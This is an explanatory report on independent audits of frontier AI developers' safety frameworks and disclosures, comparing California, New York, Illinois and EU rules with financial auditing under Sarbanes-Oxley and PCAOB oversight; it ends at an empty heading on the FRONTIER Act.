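# Independent audits of frontier AI developers' safety disclosures

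## What it means to attest to a safety disclosure

In an independent audit of a safety disclosure, an outside party examines a company's records, systems and staff, then signs a conclusion on whether the company did what the disclosure says. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, publish these disclosures to describe how they mean to keep their models from contributing to a catastrophe. The practice borrows from accounting, where an outside auditor signs an opinion on a company's accounts so that investors can rely on them.

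Most AI audits of this kind have yet to happen. Illinois enacted the first state law requiring them in July 2026. The duty to hire an auditor starts in 2028 at the earliest, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a White House accord in September 2026 and have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Those pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

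### Frameworks and transparency reports

A frontier AI framework is a developer's own set of protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risk. In September 2025, California enacted a law requiring some developers to publish one. The statute, archived in AGORA as *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its framework rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model escaping the control of its developer or user, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological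 or nuclear weapon.

The framework has to describe the developer's approach to ten matters. Some concern the model, including which capability thresholds signal danger, what mitigations follow when a model crosses one, and how the company reviews both before it releases the model or uses it heavily in-house. The rest concern the company, including security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), incident response, outside assessors, internal governance, recognised standards, risks from internal use, and revisions to the framework. California lets the developer decide how to address these matters but legally requires it to follow the framework it writes.

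Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for this statute. Anthropic says the document covers cyber offence, the four weapon types, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. It sorts model capabilities into tiers for each risk, and explains the mitigations and how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic also keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the governance research centre GovAI, calls it the first framework of its kind and counts 11 companies that followed. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has chapters on risk reports, redactions and external review. An auditor at a company with two such documents has to decide early which one to audit against, because a promise in one may be missing from the other.

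A transparency report covers one model. Under SB 53, a developer must publish it before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report is often part of a longer document called a system card. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps they took to meet the framework.

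OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra is a recent example of the findings that go into such a report. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, each with required safeguards. A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a model at "Critical" could open new ones. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The September text is an announcement, not the statutory report, but it follows the same reasoning, from a threshold in the framework to an assessment, a result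 and the safeguards that follow. Between the two dates, OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the standard can change in the middle of a year under audit.

The public had no way to check the August announcement, because its conclusion rested on internal evaluations and expert assessments of an unreleased model. This is the main reason many people came to think that publication isn't enough. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that more disclosure alone cannot solve the problem, because many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and take expert judgment to interpret. They add that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or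 let a reader see whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) find in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that even inside the companies, directors, senior managers and staff on other projects may not know whether their colleagues follow the framework. Rival developers have a stake too, because some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have released.

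### The parts of an attestation

Accountants have a general form for checks of this kind that also works for non-financial subjects. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the main international standard, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), covers engagements on matters other than historical accounts, such as a greenhouse gas statement or a company's compliance with a law.

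The *responsible party* answers for the thing under examination, which for a safety disclosure is the developer. The *practitioner* is the person or firm that gathers the evidence and signs the report. The *intended users* are the people who will make decisions based on the report. For a frontier AI company, they might be a regulator, an insurer, a large customer or the public. They can include the developer, but the developer cannot be the only one. Under the IAASB's rules, the practitioner cannot also be the responsible party, an intended user or the party that commissions the work. The developer may commission and pay for the audit, which raises questions about independence.

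The *subject matter* is the developer's conduct over a stated period: the tests it ran, the safeguards it installed, who approved a release and on what grounds. The IAASB separates this conduct from any statement about it, such as a declaration by management that the company followed its framework in 2028. In the IAASB's strict terms, the practitioner tests someone else's statement in an attestation and measures the conduct first-hand in a "direct engagement". In looser usage, both are attestations. The amount of work differs little, since the IAASB expects evidence of similar quantity and quality in either case.

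*Criteria* are the benchmarks, here the framework and the statute behind it. The IAASB wants them to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable enough that different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results. It rules out vague descriptions of expectations. A developer's framework does not easily meet these requirements. Practitioners may ordinarily presume that criteria from a law or a recognised expert body are suitable, but this presumption doesn't cover criteria a company writes for itself, and a developer has reasons to leave out what it would find hard to do. Users also need access to the criteria, yet SB 53 lets developers redact published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If a commitment is redacted, public readers can learn at most that the company met a standard they cannot see.

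*Evidence* has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and a lot of weak evidence may not make up for a lack of strong evidence. The IAASB generally considers what practitioners observe directly more reliable than what people tell them, and records made at the time more reliable than later recollections. An auditor who sees a release check block an untested model therefore has better evidence than one who hears from a manager that the check exists. The last part is the *conclusion*, which the practitioner must put in a written report.

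### Reasonable and limited assurance

Conclusions come in two strengths, which a reader can tell apart by their grammar. A reasonable assurance conclusion, adapted to an AI developer, would read: "In our opinion, the developer complied, in all material respects, with its frontier AI framework during 2028." The practitioner states a positive opinion, having done enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level.

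A limited assurance conclusion would read, "Based on our work, nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe the developer failed to comply, in all material respects, with its framework during 2028." The practitioner does less work than for reasonable assurance and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The conclusion uses a double negative because the practitioner can honestly report only what those limited checks found.

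The threshold for what counts as material is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, since it depends on what would influence users' decisions. Criteria that are unsuitable for one are also unsuitable for the other, so a developer with a vague framework cannot solve that problem by choosing limited assurance. Limited assurance covers a wide range, from raising users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance. The IAASB adds that a wrong conclusion can sometimes harm users so much that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful to them. Audits concerned with mass casualties seem like strong candidates for that exception. Brundage and colleagues think two levels are too coarse for AI and propose a four-level scale, the AI Assurance Levels.

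Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because auditors test samples, controls have inherent limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. A conclusion about a process also ordinarily covers only the period examined, so an opinion on 2028 does not assure readers that the same safeguards will work in 2029.

Attestation differs from four related activities. A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, whereas an attestation concerns how the company acted on such measurements. Red-teamers attack a system to find out how it fails and list its weaknesses, but they don't reach an overall conclusion against criteria. A certifier checks a company against a general standard, such as the information security standard ISO 27001, for which Anthropic is certified, while an attestation can judge a company against its own promises. Internal auditors may do much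 the same testing, but they belong to the company and work to improve its governance and controls. An external auditor can use the results of all four as evidence.

### Between publication and approval

Audited attestation is a middle tier of oversight. The tier below it is publication without an audit, which is what California requires under SB 53. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency for accountability, and the legislature passed it without the annual independent audits in its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. Outsiders learn what the developer chose to write. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law prohibits materially false statements unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The developer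 still decides whether to release a model.

From an audit, the outsider also learns that a competent and independent person saw the confidential records and reached a conclusion about them. In Illinois, the auditor must also identify material deviations from the statute, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. The auditor can embarrass a developer but cannot stop a release, and an annual report may arrive long after the model's release. A company could choose to give the findings more force. In all but their most minimal design, Homewood and colleagues suggest that a developer delay certain actions until it complies in key areas.

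When a release requires a regulator's approval, the regulator can stop it by withholding consent. An American drug company, for example, may not market a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so anyone who sees the drug on sale knows that a public authority examined the evidence and found it good enough. The United States has not adopted this approach for AI. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* in September 2026 that the country would stay with self-regulation. The middle tier appeals to Brundage and colleagues partly because governments don't have to supply all the technical expertise and speed themselves. Under that tier, however, nobody outside the company can veto a release.

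### Three questions an auditor might answer

Suppose a framework commits a developer to test every model for hacking ability before release, and to put a misuse filter on any model above a threshold. Someone who wants to rely on that commitment could ask three questions, each of which takes a different kind of work to answer.

A compliance audit checks only whether the developer did what it said. Auditors can determine this from dated test results, a signed release approval and a log of when a safety filter went live. This kind of audit is the closest to what accountants already know how to do.

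A safety filter can run on every request and still let a patient attacker through. To find out whether the filter works, the auditor has to attack it or judge the quality of someone else's attempt, and needs to know beforehand what failure rate still counts as working. If the framework gives no figure, the auditor must find a benchmark elsewhere or leave the question out of the audit.

A filter that meets its target will still miss something. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable depends on how bad the harm could be, who would bear it and what people gain from the model. Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, which concerns whether a framework and its implementation are enough for the risks at hand. Auditors have no settled benchmark for adequacy comparable to the accounting rules for a balance sheet, and people disagree about whether auditors should judge it at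 all. The distinction matters because a developer that promises little can keep every promise, and its auditor can truthfully sign a clean opinion on compliance.

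## The model being copied: financial audits and internal-control attestation

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the rules that auditors apply to the accounts of public companies in the United States, known as generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). Because a company does not write these rules itself, it cannot earn a clean opinion by promising little. Frontier developers write their own frameworks, so this part of the model does not transfer. AI auditors can still borrow how accountants divide work between a company and its auditor, and how they judge a company's internal controls.

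### Who signs what

Every year, a company's management prepares its balance sheet, income statement and related accounts under GAAP. An outside accounting firm examines them, testing samples of transactions, and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly in all material respects. The company pays for the work, but its audit committee, a group of independent directors, hires the auditor.

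Until 2002, federal law required no more outside checking than this for most companies. After the energy trader Enron collapsed following years of clean audit opinions, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which extended the checks to the internal controls behind the accounts. A typical control requires a clerk to match each invoice to a shipping record before anyone books the sale. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019) lists bad arithmetic, misapplied accounting rules and fraud as the problems such controls should address.

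The Act divides responsibility for controls among top executives, management and the outside auditor. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer personally certify that they have reviewed each periodic report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, and that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about serious control problems. Under section 404(a), management assesses the company's controls over financial reporting each year and publishes its conclusion. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor to attest to those controls, though Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have exempted many smaller companies from this requirement.

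The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to regulate the firms that audit public companies. The PCAOB's standard for the 404(b) opinion, *AS 2201*, requires the auditor to examine the controls and the accounts together and to use the same recognised control framework that management used for its own assessment.

The opinion on the accounts covers a year's results, but the opinion on controls applies to a single date, usually the last day of that year. If management replaces a broken control in September and the new one runs long enough for the auditor to test it, the auditor can ignore the old one in the controls opinion. Investors lose little, because the audit of the accounts still covers the transactions from January to September. A developer whose misuse filter failed for eight months before being fixed could also receive a clean opinion as of 31 December,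 but no second audit would detect what attackers did during those months. An AI safety opinion therefore needs to cover the whole reporting period.

### Grading a broken control

Auditors sort control failures by severity. A *control deficiency* exists when a control's design or operation does not let staff prevent or catch misstatements in time during their normal work. The design is deficient if a necessary control is missing, or if the control would fail even when everyone followed it. The operation is deficient if people do not carry out a well-designed control, or if the person responsible for it lacks the authority or skill to do so.

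A *material weakness* is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement. A *significant deficiency* is less severe but still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting.

Under AS 2201, the severity of a control deficiency depends on how likely a misstatement is and how large it could be, not on whether one has happened. If an accountant who must review every manual change to the books skips a few small entries, the auditor will probably record only a deficiency. If anyone in the finance department can book revenue of any size without review, and no later check would catch a false entry, the auditor has probably found a material weakness, even if every entry this year was honest. The auditor does not have to put a percentage on the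 likelihood, but does have to consider whether another control would catch the error and whether several small deficiencies add up to a material weakness.

This is the standard's most useful idea for AI safety. AI auditors need to be able to call a safeguard inadequate before a catastrophe happens, and accountants have two decades of practice in judging controls this way. To borrow the accountants' scale, though, AI auditors need a counterpart to "material misstatement". "Releasing a model above a capability threshold without the promised safeguard" might work, but "managing risk poorly" would be too vague.

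The grade also determines who learns of the failure. An auditor who finds even one material weakness must issue a public adverse opinion on the controls, although the accounts may still get a clean opinion. The auditor reports significant deficiencies in writing to the audit committee and lesser ones to management, and investors ordinarily learn of neither from the auditor's report. The auditor also may not assure investors that there were no deficiencies less severe than a material weakness, because auditors are not required to search for them.

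### Working from the top down

Large companies have far more controls than an auditor can test, so the PCAOB has auditors work from the top down. They start with the accounts as a whole and identify where a material misstatement could plausibly arise.

The auditor looks first at controls that affect the entire company, such as the board's oversight, the integrity of senior management and the safeguards against executives overriding the rules. If these are precise enough, the auditor can do less testing of lower-level controls. Next, the auditor identifies the accounts that could plausibly contain a material misstatement and the claims within each one. A revenue figure, for example, implies that the sales took place, and a figure for debts implies that none are left out.

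For each claim, the auditor asks what could go wrong and often does a "walkthrough", following one transaction from its origin through the company's systems to its financial records. The auditor uses the same documents and software as the staff and questions the staff at each important step. The auditor then chooses which controls to test, leaving out any that are redundant.

The auditor first tests whether a control would work if people followed it, and then whether they do. The PCAOB ranks the usual tests from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting records and independently performing the control again. Asking staff is not enough on its own to show that a control works. Riskier controls need more evidence, and auditors are supposed to vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them.

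A safety auditor could take the same approach, starting from the catastrophic outcomes that a framework covers and working down to the release checks, access rules and filters meant to prevent them. Two PCAOB rules would matter a great deal in such an audit. First, an auditor must test a control directly and cannot infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts. By that standard, a developer's record of no catastrophes is not evidence that its safeguards work. Second, an auditor whose client restricts the work must either decline to give an opinion or withdraw. AI developers have good reasons to guard their model weights and security details, so this rule could often apply to AI auditors.

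### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, writes their auditing standards and disciplines them. It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors review a selection of finished audits, and it publishes a report on each firm.

Most readers of those reports look first at the Part I.A deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without gathering enough appropriate evidence to support it. A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its latest report on Deloitte. The rate probably also overstates how often audits in general fall short, because inspectors choose most of the audits they review based on risk and only some at random.

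*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) compares the newest inspection figures for the six largest firms, released in August 2026, with those from the two previous years. The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) together audit companies worth about 80% of the US stock market.

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
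|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The Big Four's combined deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 before falling, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), which puts the rate for all inspected firms at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Auditors of brokerage firms do worse, with inspectors faulting 66% of the audits they picked in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). So even in a mature profession with detailed standards, inspectors regularly find opinions that auditors signed without enough evidence.

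The sudden improvement to 8% is hard to explain. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its fall from 28% to 5%. George Kramer, who worked for 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts the numbers. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he calculates that chance alone would produce a drop this large about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%.

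Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board, or the SEC above it, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. Audit firms see a draft of their report and can contest it in private. Under the second Trump administration, the SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff substantially. Kramer admits that this explanation is speculative, because the law keeps the process confidential. Inspectors may also have chosen less risky audits to inspect, which would lower the rate even if the quality of the firms' work had not changed.

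Other signs point to lighter oversight. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is nearly 10% below the previous year's (PCAOB, *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, 2025). It brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, and penalties fell by half to around $17.6 million (Bloomberg Tax, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). In August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to focus more on how audit firms control the quality of their own work. A new quality control standard takes effect on 15 December, after the SEC approved amendments to it in November (Bramwell, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*, 2026).

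### What auditor attestation costs and catches

Because lawmakers gave small companies extra time and later exemptions, researchers can compare companies that had to comply with section 404 with similar ones that did not. Iliev (2010) used two such cut-offs in *The effect of SOX section 404*. American companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) under $75 million could delay section 404 entirely, while foreign companies with a float under $700 million could delay only the auditor's part. Comparing companies on either side of these cut-offs helps to separate the law's effects from other changes affecting business after 2002.

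Iliev found that section 404 made companies report earnings more conservatively, which was one of its aims, but that it also imposed real costs and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies. This is strong evidence about how compliance affected those companies' shareholders. It is weaker evidence about AI safety audits, because a share price reflects benefits to a company's owners, and most of the people a safety audit protects own no shares in the developer.

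In *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated how many exempt companies told investors that their controls were effective when they probably were not, and the losses that followed. Between 2007 and 2014, exempt companies saved about $388 million in audit fees. For the same period, the researchers attribute about $719 million in lower earnings to weaknesses that companies failed to fix, and a delayed fall in market value of about $935 million to weaknesses that investors did not know about. The two losses may overlap because share prices partly reflect expected earnings, so adding them could exaggerate the harm. Either loss alone is larger than the savings, though the researchers had to infer the hidden weaknesses from a statistical model.

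Auditors miss weaknesses too. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected their published accounts and traced the original errors to weak controls, so the weaknesses had certainly existed. Only about a third of the companies had reported them at the time, and the share declined over the years. Larger companies and clients of large audit firms were less likely to have reported one. The sample leaves out companies that found and fixed a weakness before it did damage, so a third is not the detection rate for control audits in general. But the researchers could count the misses only because corrections to the accounts exposed them. If a safety auditor overlooks a weak safeguard and nobody attacks it, the miss may never be exposed.

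Pressure from inspectors seems to improve control audits. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) reports that when inspectors found more faults in audit firms' control audits, the firms issued more adverse opinions on controls, including to clients whose accounts were in fact misstated, and charged higher fees. If Kramer is right about the PCAOB's recent leniency, some of that benefit may now be fading.

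*SOX after Ten Years*, a review by John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan, finds that reporting quality seems to have risen since 2002. But it finds only weak evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act caused the improvement, and inconclusive research on the Act's net benefit to society.

Regulators have kept narrowing the requirement anyway. When the SEC exempted more low-revenue companies in 2020, it accepted that weak controls and corrected accounts might become more common among them. In May 2026, it proposed requiring a 404(b) attestation only from companies with a public float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years. Newly listed companies of any size, including an AI developer that went public, would be exempt for at least five years. The SEC estimates that the proposal would exempt about 60% of the companies now subject to the requirement, according to the Center for Audit Quality's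 *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework*.

The SEC argues that the companies still subject to the rule would account for about 93.5% of the market's public float, and that the savings would encourage more companies to go public and stay public. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the agency that Congress meant the relief for new companies to be temporary, while the proposal would make it the permanent default for about 81% of companies. The SEC's case rests on how little investor money is at stake in small companies. That reasoning would be weaker for exempting small AI developers, because revenue is a poor guide to how much harm a model could do.

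### What carries over to AI safety

A retailer's auditor can learn a lot from a sample because one sale is much like the next. A frontier developer may release only a few major models a year, each with different capabilities and safeguards, so a well-handled release in March is weak evidence that the one in October was handled well. Some controls repeat, such as a filter that screens every request, and the accountant's methods suit these better. Brundage and colleagues add that changes to a model or its surrounding software can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

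| Feature | In a financial audit | In an AI safety audit | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled criteria | An outside body writes the accounting rules | The developer writes its own framework, and standards for outside assessment are at an early stage | Not yet |
| Repeated transactions | Thousands of similar entries let a sample stand for the rest | Major releases are few and differ from one another, though some safeguards run constantly | Partly |
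| A licensed profession | States license accountants, and the PCAOB registers and inspects the firms | Auditors have no established licence, and developers usually grant access through individual contracts. Brundage and colleagues want an overseer modelled on the PCAOB | Not yet |
| Investors who can sue | Shareholders can sue over false statements and measure their losses in dollars | The public would suffer much of the harm, and its right to sue an auditor is uncertain | Mostly not |
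| Errors that surface later | Corrected accounts expose some wrong opinions | A weak safeguard may go unnoticed until someone exploits it | Poorly |
| Signed statements by management | Executives certify the reports and assess the controls before the auditor gives an opinion | A named executive could sign a statement of compliance for the auditor to test | Yes |
| Grading failures by possible harm | A material weakness counts even if the accounts are correct | A missing safeguard could count before anyone is hurt | Yes, once auditors agree on what is material |
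| Top-down testing | The auditor works down from the accounts to the controls that matter most | The auditor could work down from catastrophic outcomes to specific safeguards | Yes |

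## What the laws, bills and agreements require

Lawmakers in three states have drafted requirements for developers to hire an outside safety auditor, but only Illinois has enacted one. California's governor vetoed the first attempt in 2024. California and New York each passed a frontier AI law in 2025 after removing the audit requirement. A U.S. House bill would require audits nationally, and six companies have made a voluntary promise to the White House. The auditor's duties differ considerably across these texts.

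### California's two attempts

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An early version would have started annual third-party audits in 2028, but the version the legislature passed that August moved the start up to 1 January 2026. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and of some expensive fine-tuned versions.

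Under SB 1047, the auditor would have checked compliance with every safety duty in the bill, including some that went well beyond developers keeping their own commitments. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. To confirm compliance with that rule, an auditor would almost certainly have had to decide what risk was reasonable, so the compliance audit included an adequacy assessment.

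The bill was also more practical about auditing than the laws that followed it. Developers had to write their safety protocols "in an objective manner and with sufficient detail and specificity" for a third party to tell whether staff had followed them. Once a year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance and describe how they had verified it, much as executives certify accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A state agency would have had until January 2027 to write binding rules for the audits. That was a year after the first audits fell due, so the first auditors would have had little guidance beyond "best practices for auditors".

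The penalties were large by later standards. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. If the compute cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. Auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules could also be fined up to $10 million in total for related violations.

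OpenAI argued that Congress should make rules of this kind and that the bill would drive talent and companies out of California. Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, warned that it would hurt academic and open-source research. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

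Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that because the bill regulated models by their size and cost, it could burden harmless uses of a large model while missing a smaller, specialised one that was just as dangerous. He also wrote that it might give the public a false sense of security. He did not cite the audits as a reason for the veto.

Newsom then asked a group of experts co-led by Li for advice on frontier AI policy. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency backed by third-party verification. In July, Wiener rewrote a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the report, and included annual independent audits starting in 2030. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups opposed the bill, saying it singled out large developers and ignored smaller ones whose models might be equally dangerous. OpenAI urged Newsom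 to treat companies that met federal or European requirements as compliant with California's.

The version of California's SB 53 that Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 dropped the audit requirement. It instead requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they use third parties to assess risk, which a developer could satisfy by describing a very modest practice. Developers must still follow the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can enforce this, but the law does not require an auditor to report violations.

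### New York and the European Union

An early draft of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but neither the office's reviews nor any other part of the Act amounts to an independent audit. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

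The European Union relies on outside evaluators. Its AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes a way to meet those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

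Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their riskiest models, in addition to doing their own testing. The two main exceptions are when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company searched properly but could not find a qualified evaluator. An earlier draft asked for outside assessment of systemic risk more broadly.

These evaluators study the model. The Code doesn't require anyone independent to check whether the company followed its framework. The company assesses its own adherence and reports the result to the EU's AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission, which the AI Office is part of, has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with $20 billion in turnover could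 be fined up to $600 million, far more than any American state law allows.

### The Illinois Act

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Public Act 104-0538, on 6 July 2026. Much of it repeats California's SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the ten matters a framework must address. The penalties match New York's, and the main addition is an audit requirement.

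The Act covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties, including the audit, apply to a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory owned by a large technology company therefore counts as large, while an independent laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue does not, however capable its models are.

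The duties arrive in two stages. From 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect:

- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, naming its major owners and contacts, and paying a share of the cost of running the scheme. The agency can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file.
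- Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.
- Large developers must send the agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.
- Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate against safety staff who report violations.

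From 1 January 2028, a large developer must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to hire its auditor, but the Act gives it no such period for the framework. Most large developers already publish a framework under California law, so the audit is the main new burden in 2028.

The auditor must report on the developer's compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the framework rules. That section requires developers to "comply with" their frameworks, so the auditor must check whether the company did what its framework said it would. The section also contains the rules on transparency reports, redactions and misleading statements. Read literally, it would require the auditor to consider whether the company misled anyone about catastrophic risk in a blog post or an executive's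 interview, so most auditors would probably want to settle in advance which statements they will examine. The audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

Illinois sets no date by which the auditor must finish. A developer must retain an auditor every year and publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. A company that hired its first auditor in November 2028 and received the report the following June could release the first public report on its conduct in July 2029 and plausibly argue that it had met every deadline. The Act also does not specify which months an audit must cover. An auditor who started in January 2028 would find almost no conduct to test under the new Illinois duty, and might have to examine how the company had previously followed its framework under California law.

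The attorney general can sue a large developer that hires no auditor, fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, does not report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a negligible share. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act, and it contains no fines for auditors.

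Since breaking the framework is itself a violation, an auditor's report of a serious deviation also gives the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. The audit therefore has more force than its modest fines suggest, and the company has a reason to dispute every finding before the auditor signs. The attorney general is entitled only to a redacted copy of the report, whereas SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general request the full version. A company has to explain its redactions as far as it safely can, but officials who doubt the explanation have no right under the audit provisions to see what was removed.

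### What could displace the Illinois audit

A developer can satisfy the Illinois Act by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated. The federal regime must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and its incident-reporting rules must be at least as strict as those in Illinois. It must also require independent third-party audits that are at least as strict as the state's and that cover incident reporting, which the state's own audit does not. A developer that chooses this route and breaks the federal rules also violates the Illinois Act.

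The Illinois Act's audit requirement can survive only if the federal government leaves states room to decide. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Act is vulnerable to that argument because it governs how companies based mostly in California run their safety programmes. A possible counterargument is that the Act covers only developers doing business in Illinois, and that many ordinary consumer laws also affect companies elsewhere. The Act has a severability clause, so its other duties could survive if a court struck down the audit requirement.

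Congress could also override state law directly. It has tried before, as Duball notes, and Republican leaders have kept looking for a bill that would pass.

### The FRONTIER Act

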